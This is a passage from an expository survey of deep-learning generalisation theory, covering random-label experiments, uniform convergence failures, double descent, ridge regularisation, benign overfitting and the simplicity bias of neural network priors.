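| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

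The random labels took longer to fit, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the team had shuffled or replaced with Gaussian noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels until it reached 90 per cent, the error rate of guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels without retuning.

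Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The network first uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them all distinct. Each of n rectified linear units has a threshold just below a different projected input, so it outputs zero for every lower input. The n output weights can be set one at a time, starting from the lowest input, because each new unit does not change the earlier outputs. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the four networks.

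These results put the Rademacher complexity at or near its maximum. A network that reproduces random plus and minus signs exactly has a match of 1 with them, the highest possible for functions that output plus or minus one. The experiment used ten labels, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same of the related two-label problems. When the loss counts mistakes, the losses have half the complexity of the functions, so the bound of 2 Rad(F) on the expected largest gap is 1, which rules nothing out. The VC bound also rules nothing out, because it needs about 44 examples per unit of VC dimension, and a class that shatters the 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000.

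The same problem affects any bound that depends only on the class, the inputs and n, and that holds for every labelling of the inputs. With random labels, Inception had a gap of 90 percentage points, so such a bound must be at least 0.9, barring an unlucky sample. The bound does not depend on the labels, so it is also at least 0.9 for the real ones, where Inception's gap without regularisers was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, because it does not depend on the labels either.

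Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, made this into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure that has the same value on natural and randomised data cannot explain why learning succeeds on one and fails on the other. Measures of the trained network, rather than of its class, could pass this test. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a plain network reached zero training error on both true and random labels, but its inner weight matrices had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. A low-rank matrix acts along only a few directions, so it takes fewer numbers to describe.

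### What the regularisers contributed

The regularisers in the table are weight decay (a squared-weight penalty) and, for the two convolutional networks, training on random crops of the images. Turning them off lowered test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for Inception and 5.2 for AlexNet, and made almost no difference to the plain networks. Without them, test accuracy still ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, even though all four networks could fit random labels almost perfectly. Architecture therefore affected test accuracy far more than the regularisers did, and size does not explain its effect, since the network with the most parameters came third.

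The regularisers did matter, however. Without them, Inception's error rate rose by almost a third, from 10.95 to 14.25 per cent. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the larger Inception network fell from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent. Restoring only data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, raised it to 73.0 per cent. Data augmentation encodes prior knowledge, for instance that a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

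AlexNet can be used to test the idea that regularisers work by preventing memorisation. With weight decay on, it failed to converge on random labels, so the penalty did limit what training could reach. But on real labels, without random crops, the same penalty raised test accuracy only from 76.1 to 77.4 per cent, so most of AlexNet's success on real images must have another cause.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for good generalisation nor sufficient by itself. This is strong evidence against the claim that penalties on the weights explain generalisation, but not against priors in general, because a very wide prior on weights can still be an informative prior on functions. Wilson and Izmailov prove a simple case, for rectified linear networks without bias terms. Doubling the prior standard deviation of every weight in a network with L layers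 multiplies its outputs by 2ᴸ and has no other effect, so the prior over predicted labels is the same however wide the prior on weights is. The proof does not cover networks such as Inception that use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. But it shows how weight decay could contribute little to generalisation while the architecture contributes a lot.

The training procedure may also supply some of the bias. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that gradient descent generalises when many examples push the weights in the same direction. They illustrate this with a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has a private feature, and in the "real" dataset all of them also share a feature that predicts the label. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the shared weight four times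 as fast as each of the others, and ends with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. The model then predicts −0.8 for a held-out example with label −1. In the "random" dataset the shared feature is always zero, so the private weights all go to 1 and the prediction for the held-out example is 0.

Their measure of agreement between gradients differs greatly between real and random data for several image networks, so it passes the 2021 test. But in the six-weight example, their account matches one based on a prior. Among the weights that fit the four examples, 0.8 and 0.2 have the smallest sum of squares and are therefore the most probable under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

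Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in linear models and doubted that it explained much. They fitted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset exactly, choosing the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). With raw pixels as features, the norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but halved the error. This shows that norms are not comparable between sets of features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small norms help generalisation within one set, because changing the features also changes which functions have small norms, and so changes the prior.

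### A sample with its noise reversed

The random-label experiment showed that a network's full class can memorise any labels, but uniform convergence might still hold on the part of the class that gradient descent reaches on real data, if that part is small and well behaved. Many theorists pursued this idea after 2016, usually with bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is made as small as possible.

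They first measured how existing bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training examples correctly by a set margin. As the number of training examples, n, grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the weights moved further from their starting values, and two leading bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). At these rates, 16 times as many examples would cut the error by more than two-thirds and increase the bounds more than sixfold. They updated the weights after every example in these runs, and the problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch.

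Their main construction is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The label y is plus or minus one with equal probability, and the signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, so it ends with

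signal weights = 2nu

noise weights = Σ yᵢzᵢ

On a new input, the signal part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y, which has the correct sign. The noise part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The classifier makes a mistake only when this amount exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about 4 times in 100,000.

The output on a training input is much larger, because the noise weights include that input's own noise. The term yᵢzᵢ · zᵢ is close to 32yᵢ, so the output is about 36yᵢ and the training error is zero. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input and the labels are kept, the output becomes about 4yᵢ − 32yᵢ = −28yᵢ, and the same classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the source is as likely to produce the reversed sample as the original.

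This defeats even the tightest form of uniform convergence, which discards a set of samples with total probability at most δ and bounds the gap only for the classifiers that gradient descent returns on the remaining samples. The bound must still cover each of those classifiers on each of those samples. If δ is at most 1/4, the discarded samples and those whose reversals are discarded have total probability at most 1/2, so some samples remain along with their reversals. A classifier trained on such a sample has a true error near zero but an error of 1 on the reversal. The best possible uniform bound is therefore close to 1, although every classifier it covers predicts almost perfectly.

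Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each input came from. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified every point in this sample, even with 60,000 training points, although its test error fell at about the rate 1/√n as the number of training points n grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and intricate close to the training points. Their evidence comes from two artificial data sources and one further construction with an infinitely wide network.

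The failure is also harmless, because the classifier does badly on a sample and well on new data, whereas a learner needs protection against the opposite. Uniform convergence usually limits the gap between training error and true error in both directions. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far true error can exceed training error, would hold easily here because every returned classifier has a true error close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided in effect. They count PAC-Bayes bounds among these techniques and show that these bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. McAllester's proof is two-sided in this way, since it works with the absolute value of the gap.

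Using a prior only in the bound does not help with this classifier, but using one to change the learner might. Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which they did not study. In the linear example, ordinary weight decay would help little. With squared-error loss, it multiplies all the weights by nearly the same constant, so the classifier gives nearly the same labels. A heavier penalty on the D noise coordinates would shrink their weights towards zero and leave a classifier with few effective parameters, for which a uniform bound is small. But choosing that penalty requires knowing beforehand which coordinates carry the signal.

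Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) showed in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can still be useful when applied to a surrogate for the learned classifier. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class with a small uniform bound. The learned classifier's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the difference between the two. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This surrogate makes no mistakes, and the difference is the 4 in 100,000 calculated above. That calculation used the distribution of the noise, so the argument depends on knowledge of the source as well as on uniform convergence.

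### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov gave a Bayesian response to the random-label experiment, using their distinction between a model's support and how it spreads probability within that support. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity correspond roughly to the support alone. A model that fits random labels has wide support, which Wilson and Izmailov consider desirable because real labels could conceivably be noise. But fitting random labels does not show how much prior probability the model gave them.

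To show that the result is not specific to neural networks, they repeated the experiment with a Gaussian process whose covariance favours smooth functions. They trained one model per CIFAR-10 category, each on 15,000 images, and assigned every image to the category whose model was most confident. With random labels, the process fitted all the training data but classified 10.4 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 54.3 per cent with true labels.

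Wilson and Izmailov write that this exactly reproduces the behaviour of the networks, which slightly overstates the match. On the true labels, the Gaussian process fitted only 72.8 per cent of the training data, whereas the networks fitted nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues had already found a function that fits every true label exactly, using a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, and it classified 54 per cent of the test images correctly with no regularisation. That function is the average prediction of a noise-free Gaussian process with the same kernel as its covariance. Models other than neural networks can therefore fit true labels exactly and still generalise, as the 2016 paper recognised. The difference between Inception's 86 per cent test accuracy and this Gaussian process's 54 per cent reflects how well each model's prior suits photographs.

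Wilson and Izmailov then corrupted a growing share of the labels and measured the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 categories and of a 20-layer convolutional network on all ten. Both models could fit fully random labels, but the marginal likelihood fell as the corruption increased. It therefore differs between natural and randomised data, as the 2021 test requires, whereas the VC dimension is the same for both.

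Random labels almost always have a low marginal likelihood under any prior. The probabilities that a prior gives to all 2ⁿ labellings of n images add up to one, so their average is 2⁻ⁿ, and a purely random labelling will have a marginal likelihood below 2^(10−n) at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The higher score of the real labels is more informative because it depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior over labellings, every labelling would score 2⁻ⁿ and corrupting the labels would make no difference. The measurements were approximate. For the network, Wilson and Izmailov used a Gaussian approximation around a single trained solution, although a flexible network has many others. The direction of the trend is credible, but the values are less reliable.

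### Whether generalisation needs rethinking

Wilson argued in 2025 that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. The argument centres on what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others within a flexible class. A restriction bias instead removes solutions from the class.

Convolutional networks illustrate the difference between a hard constraint and a soft preference. The usual design starts from a plain network, deletes most of the connections and forces the remaining weights to be equal across the image. A soft version would keep the plain network and penalise both the extra connections and any differences between weights that a convolutional network would share. Wilson cites work on residual pathway priors, which soften architectural constraints in a similar way. The soft preference often did as well as a network with the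 symmetry built in when the data had an exact symmetry, and it did much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

The random-label result also appears in a well-understood model with a soft bias. Wilson fitted a degree-150 version of the penalised polynomial described earlier, and it fitted two structured functions reasonably well and pure noise perfectly. Wilson adds that similar explanations apply to other supposed puzzles of deep learning, such as double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows.

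Wilson's formal argument relies on the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds. Memorising 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which gives an Occam bound of 1.07. This is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. If a trained network that fits the real labels compresses to a much smaller file, its bound is lower. From 2017 onwards, researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds of these kinds for large networks trained on real labels. Wilson concludes that the bounds pass Zhang and colleagues' test and supply the "precise formal measure" of simplicity that the 2016 paper had said was still undiscovered.

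Both sides agree that the size of the hypothesis class does not explain why large networks generalise, and neither credits explicit penalties with most of the effect. They differ over whether an adequate theory already existed. In 2016 the theory existed as a theorem, but nobody had shown that it gave an informative bound for an overparameterised network, so Zhang and colleagues were right about the measures then in use. That defence was weaker by 2021. Wilson points out that their updated article gives PAC-Bayes a single sentence, although non-vacuous bounds had been available for four years. Zhao concludes more modestly from the experiment that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak and must also take account of factors such as margins, norms, priors or the geometry of the data.

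The test is also easy to pass. Any prior fixed in advance will almost certainly give random labels a low probability, so a prior-based measure passes whenever the real labels get a noticeably higher one. The bounds do not explain why the real labels get a higher probability, or why training finds the functions responsible. Wilson partly concedes this, calling it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward compressible functions.

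Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same point as philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a function class to a small generalisation gap. Newer accounts appeal to properties of individual functions, such as a small norm or a short description, and call those properties simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to generalisation, so calling them simplicity hides an undefended assumption. This is too strong for short descriptions, because the Occam bound does connect the length of a function's description to its generalisation gap. But the bound holds for any code, and it is small on real images only if functions with short descriptions in the chosen code fit those images. Neither the bound nor calling the functions simple shows that they do, because that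 depends on the images.

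## Regularisation in linear regression with more parameters than data, 2018 to 2025

In an image classifier, the effect of a regulariser is hard to separate from those of the architecture and the training procedure. Linear regression shares some of the odd behaviour of large networks and is simple enough for theorists to calculate the true error. Depending on its penalty, a linear model with more parameters than examples can predict fairly well or much worse than a constant guess.

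### Double descent

Textbooks usually draw test error as a U-shaped curve in model size. Small models have high bias, meaning their predictions are wrong even when averaged over many training samples. Large models have high variance, meaning their predictions change a lot from one sample to the next. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to models large enough to fit their training data exactly. They computed N random wave-like features for each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and fitted a linear model to those features. When N was above 10,000, many settings of the coefficients fitted the data exactly, and they chose the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

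As N grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell again to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. Every model beyond the peak has zero training error, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain the second descent. They attribute this descent to larger classes containing interpolating functions with smaller norms, which are smoother. In an example with ten data points on a line, the rescaled norm fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

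*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Opper and colleagues proved a version of it in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like the later double descent curves. In Duin's experiments, a linear support vector machine had no peak, even though it chooses from the same linear classifiers as the minimum-norm method, so the size of the class cannot be the cause.

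### The error with and without a penalty

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived formulas for the error. In their simplest case, the label is a linear function of p independent features, each with mean zero and variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients, or signal strength, and let γ now stand for p/n, the number of parameters per example. The excess error is the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable σ². As n and p grow with γ fixed, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution approaches

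σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

S(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

Below γ = 1, the error is all variance. Above it, the fitted coefficients are a combination of the n training inputs, so they capture only a share n/p of the signal. The first term is the bias from missing the rest. The second term comes from label noise, which spreads over more coefficients as γ grows. Near γ = 1, some combinations of features barely vary in the sample, and fitting the noise along them requires very large coefficients.

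Ridge regression adds a penalty, minimising the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is λ = σ²γ/S, which gives an excess error of

σ² × [γ − 1 − λ + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2λ)

With a signal strength of 5, a noise variance of 1 and 1.1 parameters per example, the excess error without a penalty is about 10.5, of which 0.45 comes from bias and 10 from noise. Always predicting zero would give 5. The best penalty, 0.22, reduces the excess error to about 2.0.

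| Parameters per example | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

In each row, both methods fit the same class of linear functions to the same data, so any measure of the class is the same for both. A convergence rate does not distinguish them either, because with γ fixed, both errors level off as n grows. At 1.1 parameters per example, the ratio of the errors stays above five however large the sample. At ten parameters per example, the penalty makes little difference because neither method can learn much from so little data.

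### The penalty as a prior

The best penalty is the one that a matching Gaussian prior implies. A prior variance of τ² for each coefficient gives λ = σ²/(nτ²), by the correspondence described earlier between squared penalties and Gaussian priors. If the squares of the p coefficients sum to S, the matching variance is the average square, τ² = S/p, so λ = σ²p/(nS) = σ²γ/S.

The prior variance does not have to be exactly right. In the worked case, a prior variance ten times too large gives an excess error of 3.4, and one ten times too small gives 3.1. Both are well below the excess error of 5 from always predicting zero. A learner who does not know S or σ² can choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for these features, the λ chosen this way does as well as the best λ in large samples.

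The minimum-norm solution also favours small coefficients, since it is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. In Bayesian terms, it has the same kind of prior but assumes the labels have no noise. In the worked case, fitting every label exactly requires coefficients whose squares add up to 14.5, almost three times the true value of 5. The solution therefore predicts badly because it gives the prior too little weight when the data are noisy.

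In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied whether tuning the penalty always removes the double-descent peak in test error. Without a penalty, a model with 500 features has its worst error at around 500 examples, so collecting more data can make predictions worse. They proved that with the best ridge penalty, another example never raises the expected error if the features are independent Gaussians of equal variance. They also proved that, with the best penalty, enlarging the model never raises the expected error if its features are random projections of a larger set. Both results hold for any fixed true coefficients, without averaging over a prior.

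They also found an exception with two features. In 98 per cent of cases, the input is (1, 0) and the label is 1. In the rest, the input is (0, 1) and the label is 20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty, the expected squared error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. Of this error, 8 is unavoidable. The first coordinate needs no penalty and the second needs a very heavy one, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. Separate penalties, like those MacKay gave each input in the energy competition, would solve this.

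### Penalties that rise with the order of the term

A uniform penalty also causes trouble when later features matter less than earlier ones. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model that includes only some of the relevant features. Let γ be the number of included features per example, and let the missing features carry a share 1/(1 + γ)² of the signal, with the same total signal and noise as before. Without a penalty, the error is infinite at γ = 1 and lowest, at about 4.1, around γ = 3. With the best ridge penalty, the error is lowest, at about 3.2, around γ = 1, which is close to the model size where the error without a penalty is infinite.

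With ten features per example, the error of ridge regression rises back to 4.6. The later features carry little signal, but ridge penalises their coefficients no more heavily than those of the earlier ones. If each coefficient's prior variance matched the signal it carried, extra features could not increase the error on average, because more information does not make Bayesian predictions less accurate on average when the prior is right.

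Wilson's polynomial has a graded penalty of this kind. Skalse's example, with the single data point f(1) = 1, shows the effect of such a penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients, with the square of the coefficient of xʲ multiplied by 2ʲ, the polynomial that fits the point with the smallest penalty has coefficients proportional to 1, ½, ¼ and so on. It therefore predicts 0.50 at x = 0, whether its degree is 15 or 150. With equal penalties, all the coefficients are the same, and the prediction at x = 0 falls from 0.06 at degree 15 to 0.007 at degree 150. The graded penalty works like the scaled prior that Rasmussen and Ghahramani put on the coefficients of their sines and cosines.

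### When fitting the noise does no harm

The best penalty can also be close to zero. In another model from Hastie and colleagues, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. With many more features than examples, the error is lowest as λ tends to zero, even when the labels are noisy. Like a ridge penalty, the measurement noise adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the matrix that the learner inverts, so it takes the place of an explicit penalty.

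Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. They call overfitting benign if the minimum-norm solution fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best linear function. The answer depends on the spectrum of the features, meaning their variances s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ … along uncorrelated directions. For the directions after the first k, define

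r(k) = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

R(k) = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both quantities are just the number of remaining directions. If a few variances dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a certain constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an amount to the excess error that is, up to constant factors,

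σ² × (k*/n + n/R(k*))

The k* strong directions add about as much error as they would in ordinary regression. The solution fits most of the noise in the weak directions, where each coefficient absorbs a little of it and new inputs vary too little for the resulting errors to affect predictions much.

For example, suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10, and the noise adds about (0.01 + 0.001)σ² to the error. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones. The penalty equals the total variance of the weak directions divided by n, which is 0.1, and it shrinks the strong coefficients by about 9 per cent. If the weak variances were 0.01, the penalty would be 10 and the strong coefficients would shrink by 91 per cent, losing most of the signal.

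Most spectra do not meet all these demands. When the features have equal variances, the noise adds little error only if γ is large, and the solution then loses most of the signal. If the k-th variance is 1/k², the variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, so r(k) is about k. That makes k* at least of order n, and the noise adds a constant multiple of σ² to the error at any sample size. Exponentially falling variances are worse, since r(k) never gets large. Variances of 1/k fall slowly enough, but their sum is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, among infinite spectra of the form 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign.

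More spectra are benign when the number of features is finite. Even an exponentially falling spectrum becomes benign after adding a small equal variance to every direction, provided that the number of features grows faster than n. The total added variance must grow more slowly than n but must not be exponentially smaller than n.

The spectrum of the feature covariance acts as a prior on functions, because rescaling the features changes which functions have small norms. It can make overfitting benign or harmful without changing the function class. The scaling helps only if the true function depends mainly on the directions in which the features vary most.

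Wilson also applies the term "benign overfitting", more loosely, to the penalised polynomial, which succeeds on both structured data and pure noise. That success does not show that the polynomial predicts well after fitting noisy labels exactly. If its prior variances halve with each power, r(k) is about 2 for every k, far too low for it to fit noise without harming its predictions. The theorem does not strictly cover powers of a single input, because they are not independent, but it gives no reason to expect this polynomial's overfitting to be benign in the stronger sense.

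*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the stronger kind of benign overfitting generally fails when the expected label is not a linear function of the features, even with a favourable spectrum. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still describes minimum-norm regression with a correct linear model as the best-understood case and notes that theorists know far less even about linear classification.

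### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent appears because researchers count parameters in a misleading way. They re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the horizontal axis first shows the number of leaves in a single tree and then, once that tree cannot grow further, the number of trees averaged. The error curve is U-shaped or L-shaped in each phase, and the peak occurs at the switch between them. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

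Linear regression has a similar but less obvious switch once the features outnumber the n training examples. The minimum-norm solution then makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, which are the combinations of the original features along which the training inputs vary. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n. Adding original features only improves these combinations, which the learner constructs without using the labels.

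Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters at new inputs. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the n training labels, and the count is n times the average, over new inputs, of the sum of the squared weights. For a method that averages the k nearest examples, this is n/k. With independent features and γ parameters per training example, the noise term in Hastie and colleagues' formula implies n/(γ − 1) effective parameters for the minimum-norm solution. That is ten per example at γ = 1.1 and 0.1 per example at γ = 11. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, all three double descent curves became U-shaped.

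The count has to be made at new inputs, because an interpolating model returns the training label at each training input, so the count there stays at n however many features there are. Few statisticians noticed the second descent, perhaps partly because they traditionally measured error at the training inputs, where interpolating models cannot have one. According to Curth and colleagues, MacKay's effective dimension does not explain the second descent either, because in linear regression it does not fall once p exceeds n.

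This account preserves the U-shaped curve, but class size still does not measure complexity, because the weights on the training labels depend on the penalty. At 1.1 parameters per example, the best ridge penalty in the worked case reduces the effective parameter count from ten per example to 0.67 without changing the class.

### Networks that learn their features

Other researchers have found both the peak and the benefit of tuning in neural networks, which Curth and colleagues did not study. Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten categories. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), which is the number of examples multiplied by the number of categories. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on images in 100 categories. Test error showed double descent with little or no weight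 decay, but it fell almost steadily with width when they chose the best weight decay for each network.

Test error often has no peak for regularisation to remove. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error usually fell steadily as networks grew, and that double descent appeared after the experimenters added noise to the labels. Neal's thesis on the bias-variance trade-off reports that bias and variance both fell as networks became wider. The linear formulas are consistent with the effect of label noise, since the term that produces the peak is proportional to the noise variance.

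The formulas apply more directly to very wide networks whose weights barely move as they train. The output of such a network is nearly a linear function of the changes in its weights, and the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Gradient descent on the squared error then leads to the minimum-norm solution. However, Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the features to have independent components and these do not.

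In most networks the weights move further, which changes the features. Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly alter how an interpolating model behaves. Their formulas assume a fixed spectrum, but a network that learns its features changes the spectrum during training, and therefore which functions have small norms.

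## The prior that neural networks carry, 2018 to 2026

Neural networks have a built-in prior because random settings of the weights compute some functions far more often than others. This prior is separate from the preferences that people add deliberately, such as a ridge penalty or a choice of features. From 2018 onwards, researchers measured it and tested the effect of weakening it. They also proved that on some problems the prior is enough for good generalisation, without help from the training procedure. Researchers still dispute how closely ordinary training follows the prior.

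### From random weights to random functions

The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of a network's weights, so any distribution over weights gives a prior over functions. The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the chance that a network with weights drawn from that distribution computes f. Researchers usually use the distribution that initialises the weights for training.

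A single threshold unit with two binary inputs shows how uneven this prior can be. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each of the two constant functions then has a probability of 13/48, while the function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, has a probability of 1/48. AND is rare because it requires b to be negative and w₁ + w₂, but neither weight alone, to exceed −b. The two constant functions together take up more than half of the prior on functions, even though the prior on the weights is uniform.

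Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a larger network. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units and one binary output. Seven bits have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. The team drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

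1/(r × 128 log 2)

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies, and here it has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the million most common a total of about 16 per cent. Gaussian and uniform distributions over the weights, with several variances, gave nearly the same curve. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but only about the first eight can be seen in a sample of 10 billion.

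Whether a prior that follows Zipf's law is useful also depends on which functions are most probable. Flipping every function's output wherever some fixed function g is 1 can change which functions those are, but it leaves both the Zipf curve and the VC dimension unchanged. In this network, the most probable functions were simple, as measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity that counts the distinct patterns in the string of 128 outputs. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

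Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reasoning behind such bounds is short. A program that contains the map can work out the probability of every function and give f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The complexity of f is therefore at most that length plus the length of the program. If the program is short, a probable function must have a short description. For a network the program is short, because it only has to specify the architecture and the distribution of the weights. A network with an arbitrary g built into its output would need a longer program, and the bound would be weaker.

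The bound implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, those functions are simple. It does not prove that networks favour simple functions, since a map that made all functions equally probable would also satisfy it. Whether some functions are much more probable has to be measured.

Counting how often random networks produce each labelling does not work for realistic inputs, because 1,000 images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings and the same one would almost never appear twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities from the Gaussian process that a very wide network approaches. On ten handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the frequencies from 10 million random networks closely matched these probabilities. For a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, labellings became less probable as their complexity rose,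 with complexity measured as the share of images that have a differently labelled input close by.

### Weakening the simplicity bias

These measurements show that networks favour simple functions, but some other property might explain why they generalise. Researchers could not test this by changing the bias towards simplicity in networks of rectified linear units, because the prior there hardly depends on the scale of the weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found that they could change the bias in networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at plus and minus one. Large random weights make these networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so the functions they compute are more irregular. The paper's final version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, appeared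 in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

The main experiment again used functions of seven bits. The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units, and the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, ranged from 1 to 8. The team trained each network until it was right on 64 of the 128 inputs, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any set of 64 labels, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance.

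When the target function was simple, the networks with σ = 1 generalised much better than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually learned one more complex. The gap in generalisation narrowed as the target became more complex, and both generalised badly on very complex targets.

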